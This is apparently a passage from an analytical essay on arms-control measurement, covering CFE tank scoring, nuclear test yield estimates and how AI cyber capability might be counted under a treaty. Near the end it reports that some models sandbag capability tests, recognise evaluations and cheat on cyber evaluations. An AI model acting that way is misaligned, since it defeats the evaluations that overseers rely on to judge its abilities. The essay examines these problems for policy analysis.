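Lussier (1990) used this method in *Budgetary and Military Effects of a Treaty Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, written for the US Congressional Budget Office. The effectiveness index was based on a weapon's firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The M60A1 tank was the standard, at 1.00. The improved M60A3 scored 1.11, the M1 1.31 and the M1A1 1.34. The weight for each kind of weapon usually came from the pooled opinions of military experts, who gave tanks 94 and small arms about 4 for defensive operations in Europe.

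Lussier's sample division had 150 M60A3s and 150 M1s. Multiplying each count by its tank's index and adding the results gives about 363, and multiplying that by 94 gives 34,122 points for the tanks. Helicopters, artillery, missiles and other weapons brought the division's score to 122,305. A standard American armoured division scored 130,458, so the sample was worth 122,305 ÷ 130,458 = 0.94 "armoured division equivalents". Analysts could convert every division in both alliances to this unit and compare the totals.

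The scores suggest how much quality the treaty's tank count left out. If a division like this one replaced 300 M60A1s with 300 M1A1s, its tank score would rise by 34 per cent and its total score by about 8 per cent, while the treaty count would stay at 300. This gap between count and capability is much smaller than the one MIRVs created under SALT I.

The scores may understate the gap, though. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces in M1A1s destroyed hundreds of Iraq's Soviet-designed tanks and lost very few of their own. This was partly because American crews were better trained and had control of the air, which the scores didn't include. But the M1A1s were probably more than a third more effective than the Iraqi tanks.

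Even modest improvements in quality could make up for a limit on numbers. In *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (1988), the Congressional Budget Office compared buying more modern weapons for existing American divisions, at about $48 billion over twenty years, with adding a new division, at about $41 billion. Sixty days after the Warsaw Pact began to mobilise, either would have reduced the Pact's advantage by 2 per cent. If a treaty had ruled out the extra division, the United States could have got the same result from better weapons for about $7 billion more.

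### Different scores, different winners

By NATO's figures, the Warsaw Pact had 59,800 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals before the talks and NATO had 23,000, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Lussier put the Pact's lead in ground forces at about 1.6 to 1, measured in armoured division equivalents. Lussier's ratio covered only the forces that would fight in central Europe once both sides had fully mobilised, so quality accounts for only part of the difference between the two ratios.

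Aircraft allow a cleaner comparison. The Pact had 1.8 times as many as NATO in the treaty area. Lussier scored them with a different method, TASCFORM. It rated each type on payload, range, speed and manoeuvrability, adjusted for electronics and weapons, and marked the type down as it aged. The Pact's lead in the same area, before any American reinforcements, was 1.6 to 1 on those scores.

Other analysts changed the estimated balance more by changing what they counted. Malcolm Chalmers and Lutz Unterseher compared the two tank fleets in "Is There a Tank Gap?" (1988) and argued that the Pact's lead looked much smaller after accounting for how many of its tanks were old. Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, found that the ground forces were roughly equal if NATO got credit for its greater spending on command and logistics. Estimates of the balance also depended on assumptions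 about time. A 1977 Congressional Budget Office study doubted that the Pact could bring as many as 90 divisions to the front within two weeks, as some official estimates assumed.

The Pact was far ahead by a count of tanks, moderately ahead by Lussier's scores and about level by Posen's reckoning. Each figure might be useful to a defence ministry, but the choice of measure would have determined who had to disarm.

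### Why the treaty did not use scores

A treaty based on scores would have reduced NATO's advantage, because NATO had long relied on better weapons to make up for smaller numbers. Suppose each alliance could have tanks worth 20,000 M60A1s. An alliance equipped entirely with M1A1s could then have only 20,000 ÷ 1.34, or about 14,900 tanks. Equal limits on the number of tanks let NATO keep the advantage of having better ones.

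The Soviet Union might have gained from scores, but it would have had to accept weights based on American officers' opinions or persuade the Americans to accept Soviet weights. These weights could produce odd results. In Lussier's sample division, the rifles and machine guns scored 10,088 points, more than the 9,504 for the 93 artillery pieces. A Soviet general, whose army relied heavily on artillery, would surely have objected. The weights also differed between attack and defence, so the parties would have had to agree on which set to use.

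Lussier warned that the method left out training, supply, terrain and tactics, and treated the thousandth tank as worth as much as the first. These weaknesses matter more in a legal limit than in an analyst's comparison of broad trends. Errors on the two sides of a comparison may partly cancel out, but under a legal limit a small change in a tank's score could decide whether a country had broken the treaty. The Dupuy Institute reports that the US Defense Department gradually stopped using the method officially because it was so subjective.

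A score would also have been hard to verify and keep current. An inspector can count tanks in a shed, but much of a modern tank's advantage is in its sights, ammunition and armour, which armies keep secret and often upgrade. In the 1980s the Soviet Union began fitting its tanks with reactive armour, boxes of explosive that blow outwards when a missile hits them. In 1988 the Congressional Budget Office reported a claim by the defence analyst Phillip Karber that this armour could reduce the effectiveness of 95 per cent of NATO's infantry anti-tank missiles. NATO began modifying its missiles. Under a treaty based on scores, each such step would have reopened the negotiations. The CFE Treaty avoided this argument, and its definition of unladen weight even excluded removable reactive armour.

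### Aircraft with navy markings

The parties argued bitterly even about which aircraft to count. NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and drop bombs. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to count aircraft by mission, which would have excluded interceptors that defended Soviet airspace and combat aircraft used for training. NATO feared that a definition based on missions would let countries legally keep aircraft out of the count, since an air force can give an aircraft a new mission without modifying it.

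The Soviet Union had also reassigned 500 land-based aircraft to its navy. It argued that they fell outside the talks, which did not cover naval forces, and that it needed them to balance the planes on NATO's aircraft carriers. NATO replied that painting naval insignia on a fighter would not stop it from attacking targets on land, and that nothing would prevent Moscow from transferring more. In September 1990, two months before the signing, US secretary of state James Baker said the treaty might have to leave out combat aircraft.

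Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, settled on a limit of 5,150 aircraft for any one country, which met the Soviet military's minimum demand. A separate political declaration allowed each alliance 430 land-based naval aircraft on top of the main ceiling of 6,800, with at most 400 for any one country. The Soviet Union therefore kept most of its reassigned aircraft out of the count, but it could not exempt any more by reassigning them.

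A similar dispute over ground weapons began after the signing. The Soviet Union had moved army units into its coastal defence forces and claimed that the treaty did not cover their equipment or that of its naval infantry. The other parties disagreed, since the treaty counted a tank in the treaty area even if a navy owned it. The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet Union accepted legal obligations for the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in these forces and in its Strategic Rocket Forces. The other 21 countries accepted this in a binding statement of their own.

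In both disputes a government tried to lower its count by changing who owned a weapon. This evasion differed from substitution because the weapons were no better than before. It was also easier to stop, because the other countries already knew about the equipment and only had to agree on a number for it.

### New tanks for Greece and Turkey

Newer tanks did replace older ones within NATO, and the alliance planned it. The United States, Germany and the Netherlands had more tanks than their national limits allowed, and many of these were newer than the tanks Greece, Turkey and other allies were using. The treaty let a country transfer its surplus tanks to an ally, along with the obligation to destroy an equal number, and the ally would then scrap older tanks. NATO officials called this "cascading".

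| From | Tanks | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,994 | Turkey 932, Greece 671, Spain 311 |
| Germany | 287 | Denmark 110, Norway 92, Turkey 85 |
| Netherlands | 169 | Greece 169 |
| Total | 2,450 | |

These figures come from a US Defense Department report of August 1994, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. According to the report, the plan was meant to save the cost of destroying the surplus and to modernise the alliance's equipment. The United States destroyed only 639 of its own tanks under the treaty, all of them M-47s, a model from the early 1950s.

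An example with invented scores shows the effect on quality. Suppose the United States has 100 surplus tanks that score 1.1 each, and Turkey has 100 old ones that score 0.6 each. If the United States scraps its tanks, NATO loses 110 points. If it sends them to Turkey and Turkey scraps its old ones, NATO loses 60. Either way, NATO has 100 fewer tanks and has met its obligation.

Critics said that the plan was arming two rivals who might be drawn into the wars in Yugoslavia. *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block, 1993) cited figures from the British American Security Information Council, a research group, showing that Greece had received 916 tanks, an increase of 49 per cent, and Turkey 1,057, an increase of 27 per cent. A NATO source told Block that the weapons would "significantly improve Turkey's fighting capability". Independent experts said that Greece and Turkey did not seem to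 be destroying their old tanks. If they were keeping them, the plan was increasing the number of tanks as well as their quality.

Three months later the British government gave Parliament lower official figures, saying that Greece had received 843 tanks and Turkey 837, and that the transfers had to stay within the treaty's limits, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates. The fear about numbers turned out to be mostly wrong, or at least premature, because every NATO country had met its reduction goals by November 1995. The criticism about quality was correct, because Turkey and Greece had better tanks after the treaty than before it, as the alliance had intended.

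Some of this would happen under any cap on numbers, because a country that has to scrap weapons will scrap its worst. If half of a fleet of 10,000 tanks score 0.7 each and the other half score 1.3, scrapping the 3,000 weakest cuts the fleet by 30 per cent but its total score by only 21 per cent. The average tank is then better, but the fleet as a whole is weaker. Cascading extended this scrapping of the worst weapons from each country to the whole alliance. More seriously, the cruiser builders of the 1920s spent new money on ships they might not otherwise have built.

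### How much did the treaty change?

The treaty eliminated many weapons. When the countries signed, NATO's members had to remove about 12,900 items and the Warsaw Pact's about 34,700, for a total of about 47,600. Graef puts the number eventually destroyed at more than 70,000, though the count depends on the period covered. But the rules had little effect on some categories, because both alliances were already below the ceiling for attack helicopters and NATO could have added more than 800 combat aircraft.

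The end of the Cold War was removing the threat at the same time. In 1990 Lussier estimated the ratio of Eastern to NATO ground forces in central Europe under different assumptions, using the draft ceilings that NATO had proposed. A figure above 1 means that the East was ahead:

| | Whole Warsaw Pact | Soviet Union alone |
|---|---|---|
| As of 1988 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| After the cuts the Pact had announced on its own | 1.3 | 1.0 |
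| After NATO's draft treaty | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The treaty was supposed to bring the two alliances level. By these estimates, the cuts that Mikhail Gorbachev and his allies had already announced, and the loss of those allies, would have done so without it. The Warsaw Pact ended as a military alliance in March 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up before the treaty came into force.

The tank figures support the same conclusion. Lussier expected the treaty to make the Warsaw Pact destroy 39,800 tanks, based on NATO's estimate that it had 59,800. When the treaty was signed in November 1990, the Pact declared only 33,191 and had to remove 13,191. About two-thirds of the expected reduction had therefore left the Pact's count before the treaty began. Some of those tanks were in cuts already announced, and East Germany's had passed to a united Germany inside NATO. The Soviet Union had also moved thousands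 beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not count them, and NATO's original estimate may have been too high. The move east was partly a response to the coming treaty, so the counting rules did have an effect, but not the one NATO wanted.

Without the treaty, many of the remaining tanks would probably have sat in storage for years. Destroying them was expensive, and poor countries had little reason to hurry. Economic problems forced Belarus to postpone its reductions when it still had 548 tanks to remove. It later resumed them but missed the November 1995 deadline. But as a group, the former Warsaw Pact states met their ceilings in every category. They had to cut or smash each tank to a set standard, and foreign inspectors could watch. The political change made a large attack on Western Europe unlikely, and the treaty made rebuilding the forces needed for one much slower and more expensive.

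This makes the CFE Treaty a poor test of whether a cap on numbers drives rivals to compete in quality. The rivalry it was designed for had ended, and both sides were cutting their defence budgets. The naval treaties are a better test, because the powers that signed them still thought they might fight each other, and they competed hard in whatever the treaties did not limit.

A rise in quality under a cap does not prove that the cap caused it. NATO was already choosing quality over numbers in the 1980s, when no treaty limited its tanks. The most promising option in the Congressional Budget Office's 1988 study was a set of sensors and long-range weapons that would destroy Soviet reinforcements on their way to the front. It would have cost about $50 billion, close to the cost of modern weapons for existing divisions, but it might have reduced the Warsaw Pact's advantage by 11 per cent, compared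 with 2 per cent for the modern weapons. Many of the systems were still in development, so the estimate was uncertain, but the option was clearly attractive for reasons unrelated to arms control.

The CFE Treaty capped some of the launchers and aircraft that could fire such weapons, but it did not cap the missiles or the sensors. Graef calls the treaty a great historical success but says it became less relevant because political disputes prevented the parties from adapting it to new technology. Graef thinks any future agreement would have to cover long-range precision weapons and uncrewed systems such as drones, which have become more important in surprise attacks. A treaty that counted only tanks, guns and crewed aircraft would now leave out much of what an army could use to start a war.

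## Nuclear test yields: can rivals agree on how to read an indirect measurement?

The CFE negotiators had no agreed unit for the quality of a tank, but the yield of a nuclear explosion can be measured in kilotons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither government could measure the other's tests on site, so each had to estimate their yield from vibrations in the ground thousands of kilometres away.

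The choice of limit had little to do with what seismic monitoring could show. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three. The limit applied only from spring 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger warheads first. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

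### From a seismogram to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, pressure waves that travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the height of the wave on a station's record, divide it by the wave's period, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The average over many stations is the body-wave magnitude. An increase of one unit means a wave ten times as large. A second formula turns the magnitude into a yield:

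magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, and they differ from site to site. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these values for the main American and Soviet test sites:

| Test site | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 |
| Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 |

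Suppose the Soviet Union tests a device of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08. An analyst who uses the Nevada constants gets (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67 for the logarithm of the yield, which is about 465 kilotons, or three times the limit.

The difference comes from the rock deep below the sites. Nevada is geologically young, and the upper mantle beneath it is hot and perhaps partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits the wave strongly. American analysts had derived their formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the mantle is also hot. An American test had already shown that this formula could overestimate yields elsewhere. It gave 300 kilotons for Longshot, an 80-kiloton device that the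 United States fired on an Alaskan island in 1965.

### The argument over the correction

American analysts could still use the Nevada formula for Soviet tests if they first subtracted a correction from the magnitude. The dispute was over its size. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a Nevada formula for large explosions that is close to the one above. Applied to a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, it gives these yields:

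| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 473 |
| 0.20 | 266 |
| 0.35 | 173 |
| 0.40 | 150 |
| 0.45 | 130 |

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the yield estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine say the panel did this because it did not want to underestimate a Soviet test. The smaller correction made the United States less likely to miss a violation but much more likely to make a false accusation. If the right correction was 0.40 and analysts used 0.20, they would have read a legal test at the limit as about 266 kilotons.

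*Alarming Soviet Developments*, a column in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that congressional sources said a Soviet test on 14 September 1980 had probably reached about 700 kilotons. It also reported that Soviet measurement vans had stood about twice as far away as usual and that the ground had cracked and sunk more than after earlier tests. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues later calculated that the same explosion yielded 150 kilotons. The higher figure may well have come from applying the Nevada formula without correction, since that formula gives 600 to 700 kilotons for the largest Soviet magnitudes of that period.

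Evernden and Marsh checked the official correction using Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times those from the Rayleigh waves. The official correction of 0.20 was too small for either Soviet test site. A correction of 0.35 made the two sets of yields agree for the Arctic site, and 0.45 worked better for Semipalatinsk.

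They also compared the yields with US intelligence estimates, which put the warheads on several new Soviet missiles at 300 to 600 kilotons. With the official correction, the Soviet Union seemed to have tested almost nothing in that range before 1976, but to have set off five explosions of 600 to 800 kilotons that matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 put those five at 400 to 500 kilotons, which fitted the intelligence estimates. This check was useful because it did not rely on seismology alone, though it assumed that the Soviet Union tested these warheads at full yield.

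Even at 0.45, the five largest explosions at Semipalatinsk under the treaty averaged about 175 kilotons by Evernden and Marsh's method, above the 150-kiloton limit. The critics expected some remaining seismological error to explain the excess, and thought the Soviet Union would gain nothing technically from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

### From uncertainty to accusation

In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). A classified directive, *NSDD 161*, acknowledged ambiguities in the evidence through 1984 but confirmed the finding.

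One argument that Soviet tests had exceeded the limit did not depend on the correction. The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from about 5.8 to 6.2 after the treaty's first two years. Any fixed correction lowers both numbers equally, so the yields must have roughly tripled. If the early tests had been at the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were far over it, but nobody outside the Soviet Union knew whether they had been. Soviet engineers might have tested well below the limit at first, or moved their larger tests from the Arctic to Semipalatinsk.

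Officials also argued that seismology was too imprecise to enforce the treaty. They put its uncertainty at a factor of two, which means 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be 300, twice the limit.

Van der Vink and Paine answer that a country that cheated could not count on a low reading. Only about one 300-kiloton test in 40 would read as 150 kilotons or less, and another one in 40 would read as 600 or more. Half would read above 300, compared with only one legal test in 40. A country that fired three 300-kiloton tests would therefore have a seven-in-eight chance of producing at least one reading above 300.

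This reasoning covers only errors that vary from one test to the next. If the correction for geology is wrong, it skews every estimate in the same direction, and averaging more tests will not remove the error. The original treaty dealt with this by requiring each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area. President Carter wanted a complete test ban instead, so he did not seek ratification. Senators later held back because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, partly for lack of the data that ratification would have supplied.

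### The Office of Technology Assessment's conclusions

Congress's technical advisers concluded in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that Soviet testing was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, had already reached the same conclusion from its own statistical studies. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests when analysts applied the same method. If a country tests right at a limit, about half its readings should come out slightly above it.

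The Office of Technology Assessment also thought the factor of two was out of date. Seismologists could combine P waves with two other independent measures, so that random errors would partly cancel. If each of the three methods has an uncertainty factor of 2, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power 1/√3, or about 1.5. With calibration, the Office expected a factor of 1.3, so readings of a 150-kiloton test would usually fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

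The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. This method also depends on the surrounding rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. An error of one metre in the distance to the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The claimed uncertainty was also a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using CORRTEX to calibrate the Soviet site. Seismologists could then measure yields just as accurately from a distance, and foreign technicians would not have to attend every test. Chemical analysis of the debris is more accurate, to within about 10 per cent, but it can reveal how a weapon works.

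Administration witnesses called the study flawed but did not supply technical evidence when a House committee asked for it. Van der Vink and Paine think that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX would be useless for verifying such a ban, because nobody can lower a cable beside a secret test. Both men were parties to the dispute, since Van der Vink had directed the congressional study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had placed its own seismic stations around the Soviet site. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote, soon after leaving in 1988, that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues because they made it useless for verifying a complete ban.

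### Two explosions measured by both sides

In 1987 the two governments sent weapons scientists to Geneva to help their diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they agreed to set off one explosion at each country's test site and let both sides measure each one. The yields were to be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The first test, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, embarrassed the United States. The Washington Post reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit. He was probably right, since the CORRTEX readings exceeded the limit by much less than the method's margin of error. But Washington had refused to accept measurement error as an explanation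 for high readings from Soviet tests, and it was now accepting it for its own.

The second test took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both countries kept the official results secret, but the New York Times published on-site readings of 115 kilotons from the American team and 122 from the Soviet team. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, reports that these figures agreed with the P-wave formula he and his colleagues had already been using for the site.

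The governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the rules provided for both seismic monitoring and on-site measurement with cables for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the Americans never used the new rules to measure a Soviet explosion.

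It is hard to say how much the measurements contributed to the settlement. The Bush administration had dropped the phrase "likely violation" by February 1990, but relations with Moscow had also improved greatly. The main scientific point, that the Nevada formula needed a correction, had been accepted inside the US government since 1977. The treaty took effect thirteen years later, which supports Daley's view that instruments narrow such disputes without ending them.

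### How far a calibration carries

Even a good calibration applies only to a small area. Sykes found that the Shagan River part of the Semipalatinsk site needed three different corrections. The same magnitude could correspond to yields about 50 per cent apart at its south-western and north-eastern ends. With these corrections, Sykes judged all the Soviet tests there from 1976 to mid-1988 consistent with the treaty, but could not rule out yields up to 10 per cent over the limit. The estimated yield of one explosion, on 27 October 1984, was 140 kilotons in the calculations published in 1988 and 170 kilotons in those published in 1991.

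A formula from one country can still give misleading yields in another. *On the Transportability of Ms Versus Yield Relationships* (Patton and Randall, 2014) reports that a surface-wave formula from Nevada gives about twice the yield that P waves indicate for North Korean tests. North Korea has never allowed foreigners to measure a test on site.

The rock at Semipalatinsk did not change, so a calibration made in 1988 could improve yield estimates for tests fired in 1976 as well as for future ones. The Office of Technology Assessment noted an argument that the Soviet Union would never have offered to allow calibration if it had past violations to hide. A joint evaluation of an AI model's ability to break into computers would not stay valid, because the owners of the target networks keep changing their defences. The two governments would have to keep repeating it, and each repetition could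 show a rival which weaknesses remained.

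## AI cyber capability: is there anything to count?

Missile launchers made good proxies because satellites could see them, they took a long time to build, and nobody could copy one quickly. Countries also had to test their missiles in view of a rival's radar before relying on them, and those test flights set a maximum on the number of warheads each missile could carry. A treaty on AI cyber capability would need to count something with enough of these five properties.

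Physical measurements could distinguish weapons that looked alike. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. For now, governments have to test a model to find out what it can do.

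### What a cyber score measures

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models on a set of narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. From the results it calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes in 80 per cent of attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes.

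Hours of expert work could be the missing unit, but these tasks are too short to measure the longest horizons. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests could not measure how long its horizon was, only that it was long. They also could not identify which models exceeded a treaty cap of 20 hours.

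The horizon also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI measures this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The two governments would therefore have to agree on a token limit as well as a list of tasks. They still might not get a stable ranking of models, because newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test set.

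AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. These networks had no defenders, and the model started with access to them.

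In December AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, the testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

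Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses real software and hardware instead of a simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on 226 challenges, which it had grouped by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

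GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones. So the human predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to which challenges these models would fail. The gains were also uneven across skills. In a separate set of narrower tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack but scored 52 per cent at evading detection, against 51 for the older model.

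Developers also run their own tests. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations reported. An overall ranking would still need a rule for weighing any tests on which Opus 5 scored higher.

### The same skill against different targets

Cryptography shows how much a result depends on the target. HAWK, which was designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Experts had reviewed it for two years without breaking it. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

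Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work an attacker must do. Cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. But nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's messages at risk. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

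On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the family of methods that includes HAWK. The main result was a much faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages, though the panel expects the attack to improve. The attack would also need a powerful quantum computer.

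The two results came from different models, so they are not a controlled comparison. But they show how a model's score can change while the model stays the same. If a test of cyber capability had included HAWK, Mythos Preview's score would have risen in July. After the designers withdrew HAWK, the testers would have had reason to drop it from the test, which would have lowered the score again.

Badly defended targets create the opposite problem, because a weak model may be enough to break into them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, some using cheap open models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. A treaty that restricted only the strongest models would have done little to prevent such attacks.

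### A type rule for models

An AI version of SALT II's "once MIRVed, all MIRVed" rule would treat a model and everything derived from it as one type, including copies, later versions, and versions fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular purpose. Each would count at the highest score any of them had reached.

Suppose two governments agree on a set of simulated attacks and restrict any type of model that completes more than half of them. A developer's new model completes 20 per cent. A fine-tuned version completes 45 per cent, and the original completes 60 per cent after a security firm gives it better tools. Because the restriction applies to the type, every copy of every version then counts at 60 per cent and is restricted, including one that answers customers' questions for a shop.

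The score would only determine whether a type is restricted, much as SALT II's rule determined which launchers counted as MIRVed. Adding scores together, as START I did with warheads, would make no sense because two models that each complete 30 per cent of the attacks may succeed at the same easy ones, in which case they would still complete only 30 per cent together.

The rule would deal well with improvements made after a model's first test. The version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower was a later checkpoint (a saved state of the same model), and AISI warns that such updates can change its estimates of what the best models can do. Under a type rule, the new result would immediately apply to the earlier version too. The rule would also cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model. A developer would gain nothing by giving inspectors a deliberately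 weakened version if a stronger one had already been tested.

The rule would miss a new model that a developer trained to imitate a strong model's answers. The new model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are not derived from the strong model's, so it would count as a new type with no test record. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models in this way.

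For models whose weights anyone can download, the rule would also cover copies that no government can find. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested by mid-2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If someone later fine-tuned it and raised its score above the limit, every copy already downloaded would become restricted, but nobody could recall them.

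#### Why a tested score is weaker than a tested missile

A missile's tested maximum was close to the most its owner would rely on in a war, whereas a model's best score is only the most that testers have got out of it so far. More tokens, better tools or better instructions can raise that score, and a rival's sensors cannot observe this work because it happens inside a data centre. Cyber attackers also need reliability less than missile owners do, because they often lose little when an intrusion fails and can try again.

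A model may also behave differently when tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use, and that some deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Those tests examined the model's behaviour, not its hacking skill, so they do not show that it hid any cyber capability, but they make it harder to accept a low score as proof that a model is weak.

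Other errors push scores up. A model that cheats by finding a way around a task may get credit for a skill it does not have. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can correct for this by reading the records of each run, but two rival governments would then have to agree on what counted as cheating.

The rule would also give developers a reason to avoid testing. A developer that stopped measuring cyber capability would still have a working model and would keep a lower score under the rule. The treaty would have to require testing and provide some way to check scores that looked too low.

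START I solved a similar problem with missiles tested below their capacity by setting a minimum count based on throw-weight. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a measure of general ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026 *The Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. A treaty could count each model at its own cyber score or the typical cyber score of models with a similar index, whichever was higher.

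Suppose models with an index of about 170 usually complete 60 per cent of the agreed attacks. A new model with the same index that completed only 25 per cent would be counted as completing 60 per cent. To get a lower count, a developer would have to make the model look weak at everything, which would hurt sales. Lost sales would not deter a government building a secret model for its own hackers.

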